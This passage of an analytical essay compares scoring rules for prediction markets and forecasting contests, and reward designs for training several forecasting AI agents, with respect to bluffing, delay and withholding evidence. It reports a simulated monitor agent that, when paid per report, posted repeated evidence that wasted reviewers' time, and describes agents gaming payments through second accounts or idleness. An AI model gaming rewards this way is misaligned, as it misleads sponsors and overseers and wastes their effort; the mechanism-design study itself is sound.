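where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1. Rearranging Ban's formula shows how the two differ:

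$$k(t)\left[S(r_{\text{new}},x)-S(r_{\text{old}},x)\right]+\left[k(t)-k(t')\right]S(r_{\text{old}},x).$$

The first part is Chen and colleagues' rule. The second is paid even to someone who leaves the forecast unchanged. For example, if the forecast stays at 0.5 while the weight falls from 1 to 0.8, whoever re-enters 0.5 earns 0.2 bits. Ban calls this ugly but minor, since the sponsor's expected loss stays within a fixed limit. He suggests paying it automatically.

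In return, each forecast's score has the same weight when the forecaster collects it and when the next trader pays it. The intermediate payments therefore cancel, as in an ordinary market scoring rule, and an automated market maker can run the market.

Chen and colleagues didn't prove that their rule makes traders honest. They studied two traders with independent signals who take turns indefinitely. Let $D_n$ be the average relative entropy between the price after $n$ trades and the forecast that both signals imply. They proved that in every equilibrium

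$$D_n\le D_0\,\delta^{\,cn},$$

where $c$ is a positive number that is smaller for more complementary signals. Traders may still bluff along the way, but the error shrinks exponentially. For the two coins, a step in their proof implies that if the weight halves after each pair of trades, the price must contain at least 0.43 of the 0.81 bits after one trade each.

Ban proved that a steep enough discount makes prompt honesty an equilibrium for normally distributed signals, under both the logarithmic and the quadratic score, unless the signals are perfectly correlated. The result extends to any number of experts who report on a fixed schedule, if the discount between each expert's successive reports is steep enough.

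Suppose Alice and Bob make equally accurate estimates of a number, their errors have correlation $\rho$, and they have no useful shared forecast to begin with. Under the logarithmic score, Ban's condition then simplifies to

$$\frac{\text{earlier weight}}{\text{later weight}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{2(1+\rho)}.$$

No discount is needed when the correlation is −0.5 or higher. The weight has to fall to a half at −0.75, a fifth at −0.9 and a fiftieth at −0.99.

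Ban argues that Chen and colleagues' version reduces bluffing without preventing it. But in the three-move game, a steep enough discount prevents bluffing under either formula. If Alice loses $L$ immediately by making a false first report and gains $G$ when she corrects Bob, she prefers honesty whenever the early weight times $L$ exceeds the late weight times $G$. Their conclusions differ mainly because Chen and colleagues asked what any discount achieves, while Ban asked how steep it must be.

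Steep discounts leave little reward for late news. If the weight must halve with each report, an analyst's tenth report counts for 1/512 as much as the first. Ban therefore suggests reducing the weight with each new forecast instead of each day, so that it falls fastest when news breaks and everyone is revising. The sponsor could also reset the weight without warning during quiet periods, and the sponsor's loss would stay limited if the number of resets were limited.

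At least one laboratory experiment has tested discounting with people. Chen and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Axelrod and three co-authors, in which a form of discounting encouraged early trades in a parimutuel market.

### Why a bluff can survive the discount

In the two-coin market, suppose both scores in a trade carry the same weight, and Alice's second trade has weight $w$ relative to her first. Waiting then earns her $0.5w$ bits, compared with 0.311 for prompt honesty, so waiting is worse for her once $w$ falls below about 0.62. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, this happens when $\delta$ is below 0.79.

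That threshold is an average over both sides of Alice's coin. After seeing the coin, she prefers to wait at any weight above 0.42 if it shows heads, and above 0.83 if it shows tails. But if she waited only on heads, Bob could work out her coin from her silence.

Bluffing is harder to stop. Under the logarithmic score, Alice's gain from pretending to have heads has no limit if Bob trusts her. Discounting that gain still leaves it unlimited, so no discount makes honesty an equilibrium.

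Ban's theorem excludes cases like this. Perfectly correlated normal signals together determine the outcome, as the two coins do, so a trader who knows both signals can be certain that a rival's forecast is wrong.

The sponsor can avoid the problem by limiting what a correction can earn. If the market keeps all prices between 0.01 and 0.99, the lie no longer pays once the later weight falls below about 0.30. Under the Brier score, which has a maximum, neither lying nor waiting pays once that weight is below 0.5.

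### A market that ignores the order of reports

In *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, Ghoneim and Williamson (2012) aimed to make honesty an agent's best strategy even when other agents are dishonest. In their example, two agents predict whether a company will release some software in March, and one puts the chance at 40% and the other at 70%. The agent who believes 40% expects to earn 0.02 by reporting first but 0.19 by reporting second, because the other agent's forecast then leaves more for it to correct.

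Their rule pays each agent as if it had reported after whichever rival belief leaves it the most to gain. The first agent can then expect 0.19 no matter when it reports. To stop agents from misleading each other, the rule compares them with what their rivals believed before hearing from anyone else. Every agent therefore submits two forecasts, its original private belief and its final one. The sponsor scores both from the agent's last report and pays the larger amount.

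This is expensive because one agent's payment no longer cancels another's. Under the Brier score, an ordinary market that opens at 0.5 can lose at most 0.25, while the new market can lose up to 1 per agent, or 10 with ten agents. Under the logarithmic score, the new market's loss is unlimited unless the sponsor restricts the forecasts. Ghoneim and Williamson argue that no cheaper rule would work without the usual restrictions on when and how often agents report.

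The final version of the rule also lets agents profit from submitting opposite extremes, because the sponsor pays only for whichever of their two forecasts turns out to be right. If an agent believes 70% and its only rival privately believes 50%, submitting 70% twice earns 0.04 on average under the Brier score. Submitting 100% and 0% earns 0.25 whatever happens. Paying for both forecasts would remove this incentive, but agents would then submit their updated belief twice, since it scores better than their original one.

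### Honest contests that still punish sharing

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest with a single prize can always make honesty strictly best unless it chooses the winner partly by chance. Their first mechanism, ELF (Event Lotteries Forecasting), gives forecaster $i$ of $n$ a chance of winning equal to

$$\frac1n+\frac1n\left[S(r_i,x)-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}S(r_j,x)\right],$$

where $S$ is a proper score between 0 and 1. All the forecasters report at the same time, so delay doesn't arise. Each does best by reporting its true belief, even if it thinks that the others know more.

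Under ELF, sharing evidence still lowers a forecaster's chance of winning, but only slightly. In the earlier example, where one forecaster has evidence for 90% and three rivals are at 60%, a forecaster who keeps the evidence private has a 27.25% chance of winning under the Brier version of ELF and a 90% chance when the top score wins outright. If everyone learns of the evidence, the chance is 25% under either rule. ELF therefore greatly reduces the loss from sharing, but only by giving the person who finds good evidence a much smaller advantage.

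For the same reason, nobody in a field of 100 can have more than a 2% chance of winning under ELF. A second mechanism, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent events grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But a small advantage on each event can then decide the prize, so giving evidence away once again hurts a forecaster's chance of winning.

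Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, report that the number of events ELF needs to identify the best of $n$ forecasters grows in proportion to $n\log n$, compared with about $\log n$ for an ordinary contest among honest forecasters. To their knowledge, no meaningful competition has used ELF, partly because organisers dislike choosing winners at random. They propose a contest without a lottery that scores each forecaster against the best combination of its peers' forecasts. They don't analyse information sharing, but a forecaster whose peers lack its evidence could lose points for an accurate forecast that differs from theirs.

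Hudson's zero-sum scores penalise sharing too.

### Paying for the evidence itself

A sponsor can offset this loss by paying a forecaster for how much its evidence improves other people's forecasts. In the example with three rivals, moving them from 60% to 90% raises each one's expected Brier score by 0.09, so the payment would be 0.27. The forecaster gives up only its 0.09 lead over their average score, so it does better by sharing.

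The agent could also inflate its payment by first using a second account to persuade the rivals that the chance was 30%. Its real evidence would then improve their scores by 0.36 each, or 1.08 in total. To prevent this, the sponsor would have to charge the second account for lowering the rivals' scores, as a market scoring rule charges traders for changes that lower the score.

Repeating old evidence is an easier way to exploit a payment rule. In *The Market Is the Reward* (November 2026), Chen, Peng and colleagues simulated markets on whether datasets would be released within 12 days. A monitor searched for evidence, and the sponsor paid it either for every report it posted or only for new, independent evidence. When paid per report, the monitor also posted repeats, which used up the time of the reviewers who decided how each contract should pay out. The number of contracts settled wrongly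 rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulation.

This result is weaker evidence than it looks. Chen, Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it follows largely from the simulation's assumptions that repeats would earn the monitor money and waste reviewers' time. They also had two Claude models read 481 independent news items, with and without 992 repeats. The repeats hardly affected the models' accuracy. Sonnet's Brier loss rose from 0.139 to 0.145, and Haiku's fell from 0.151 to 0.150. Repeats would therefore have cost this sponsor money without misleading these models much.

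Paying only for new evidence does not settle when agents will post it. A rule that pays for what each item adds to the evidence already posted is another form of market scoring rule. If Alice and Bob could post proof of their coins, Alice would again do better by posting second.

The Shapley value, one of the ideas behind Conitzer's proposals, avoids this by averaging an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could post. Alice and Bob would then each earn 0.406 bits whoever posted first, and the sponsor would still pay 0.811 bits in total.

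An agent can exploit this rule too by using a second account. With two independent sources that are each right 80% of the time, Alice's share is 0.230 bits. If she posts the same evidence from two accounts, the accounts' combined share rises to 0.246 bits at Bob's expense. The sponsor has to recognise duplicates, which is difficult when an agent can easily reword them. Chen, Peng and colleagues suggest treating copies of one agent that agree as a single source.

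### Choices for training several agents

Developers who train several forecasting agents together can apply the same ideas. Unlike a sponsor, they can make the reward as large as they like, because it is only a number. *The Market Is the Reward* doesn't test any of these choices. Its Claude models read the news and gave probabilities, but nobody trained them on the market's payouts. The case for each choice as a remedy for withholding therefore rests on theory.

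Developers can give all the agents a shared reward for the accuracy of their joint forecast. Informing a teammate then raises an agent's reward, and the copies trained in *Avalon-M1* shared information within their group. But an agent that does nothing gets the same reward as the one that found the evidence, so training can reinforce idleness along with good research.

Rewarding each agent for the difference it makes could solve this. The developers would rerun the forecast without that agent and subtract the resulting score from the team's. An idle agent would earn nothing. Alice and Bob would each earn 0.5 bits, and neither could earn more by hiding a coin, because the subtracted score doesn't depend on what the missing agent did. This resembles the VCG mechanism from auction theory, on which Conitzer also draws. The method requires an extra run for each agent. If the developers also want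 prompt disclosure, the reward should cover accuracy over time.

With myopic credit, each report earns only its own immediate reward, so an agent has no reason to give up accuracy now for a later gain. But the agent also has no reason to plan ahead, so it won't spend Monday on research that would raise its reward only on Tuesday. Myopic credit also doesn't help if sharing causes an immediate loss, as it does when a peer score compares an agent with a rival that has just read its evidence. And it can't prevent mistakes in learning, which led even myopic traders in Tran and Yu's experiments to withhold information.

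If agents can report only once on each question, as in the training that Afifi and colleagues used, they can't earn a later payment on that question. Developers should also fix the reporting date, because agents that can choose it may wait for others to report first. But developers then lose any updates the agents could have made after that date. An agent whose evidence also bears on another question may still have a reason to withhold it.

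Developers can also hide reports from the other agents until scoring. The developers can still read the forecasts immediately, as long as acting on them doesn't reveal them. Hiding reports protects an agent's lead without limiting how often it reports or how far ahead it plans, but the agents can no longer build on each other's work. If Alice and Bob both have heads, each privately reports 50%, and their average is 50% even though the event is certain. Someone who knew how the coins determined the outcome could work out the right answer from the two reports, but developers rarely know how pieces of real evidence combine.
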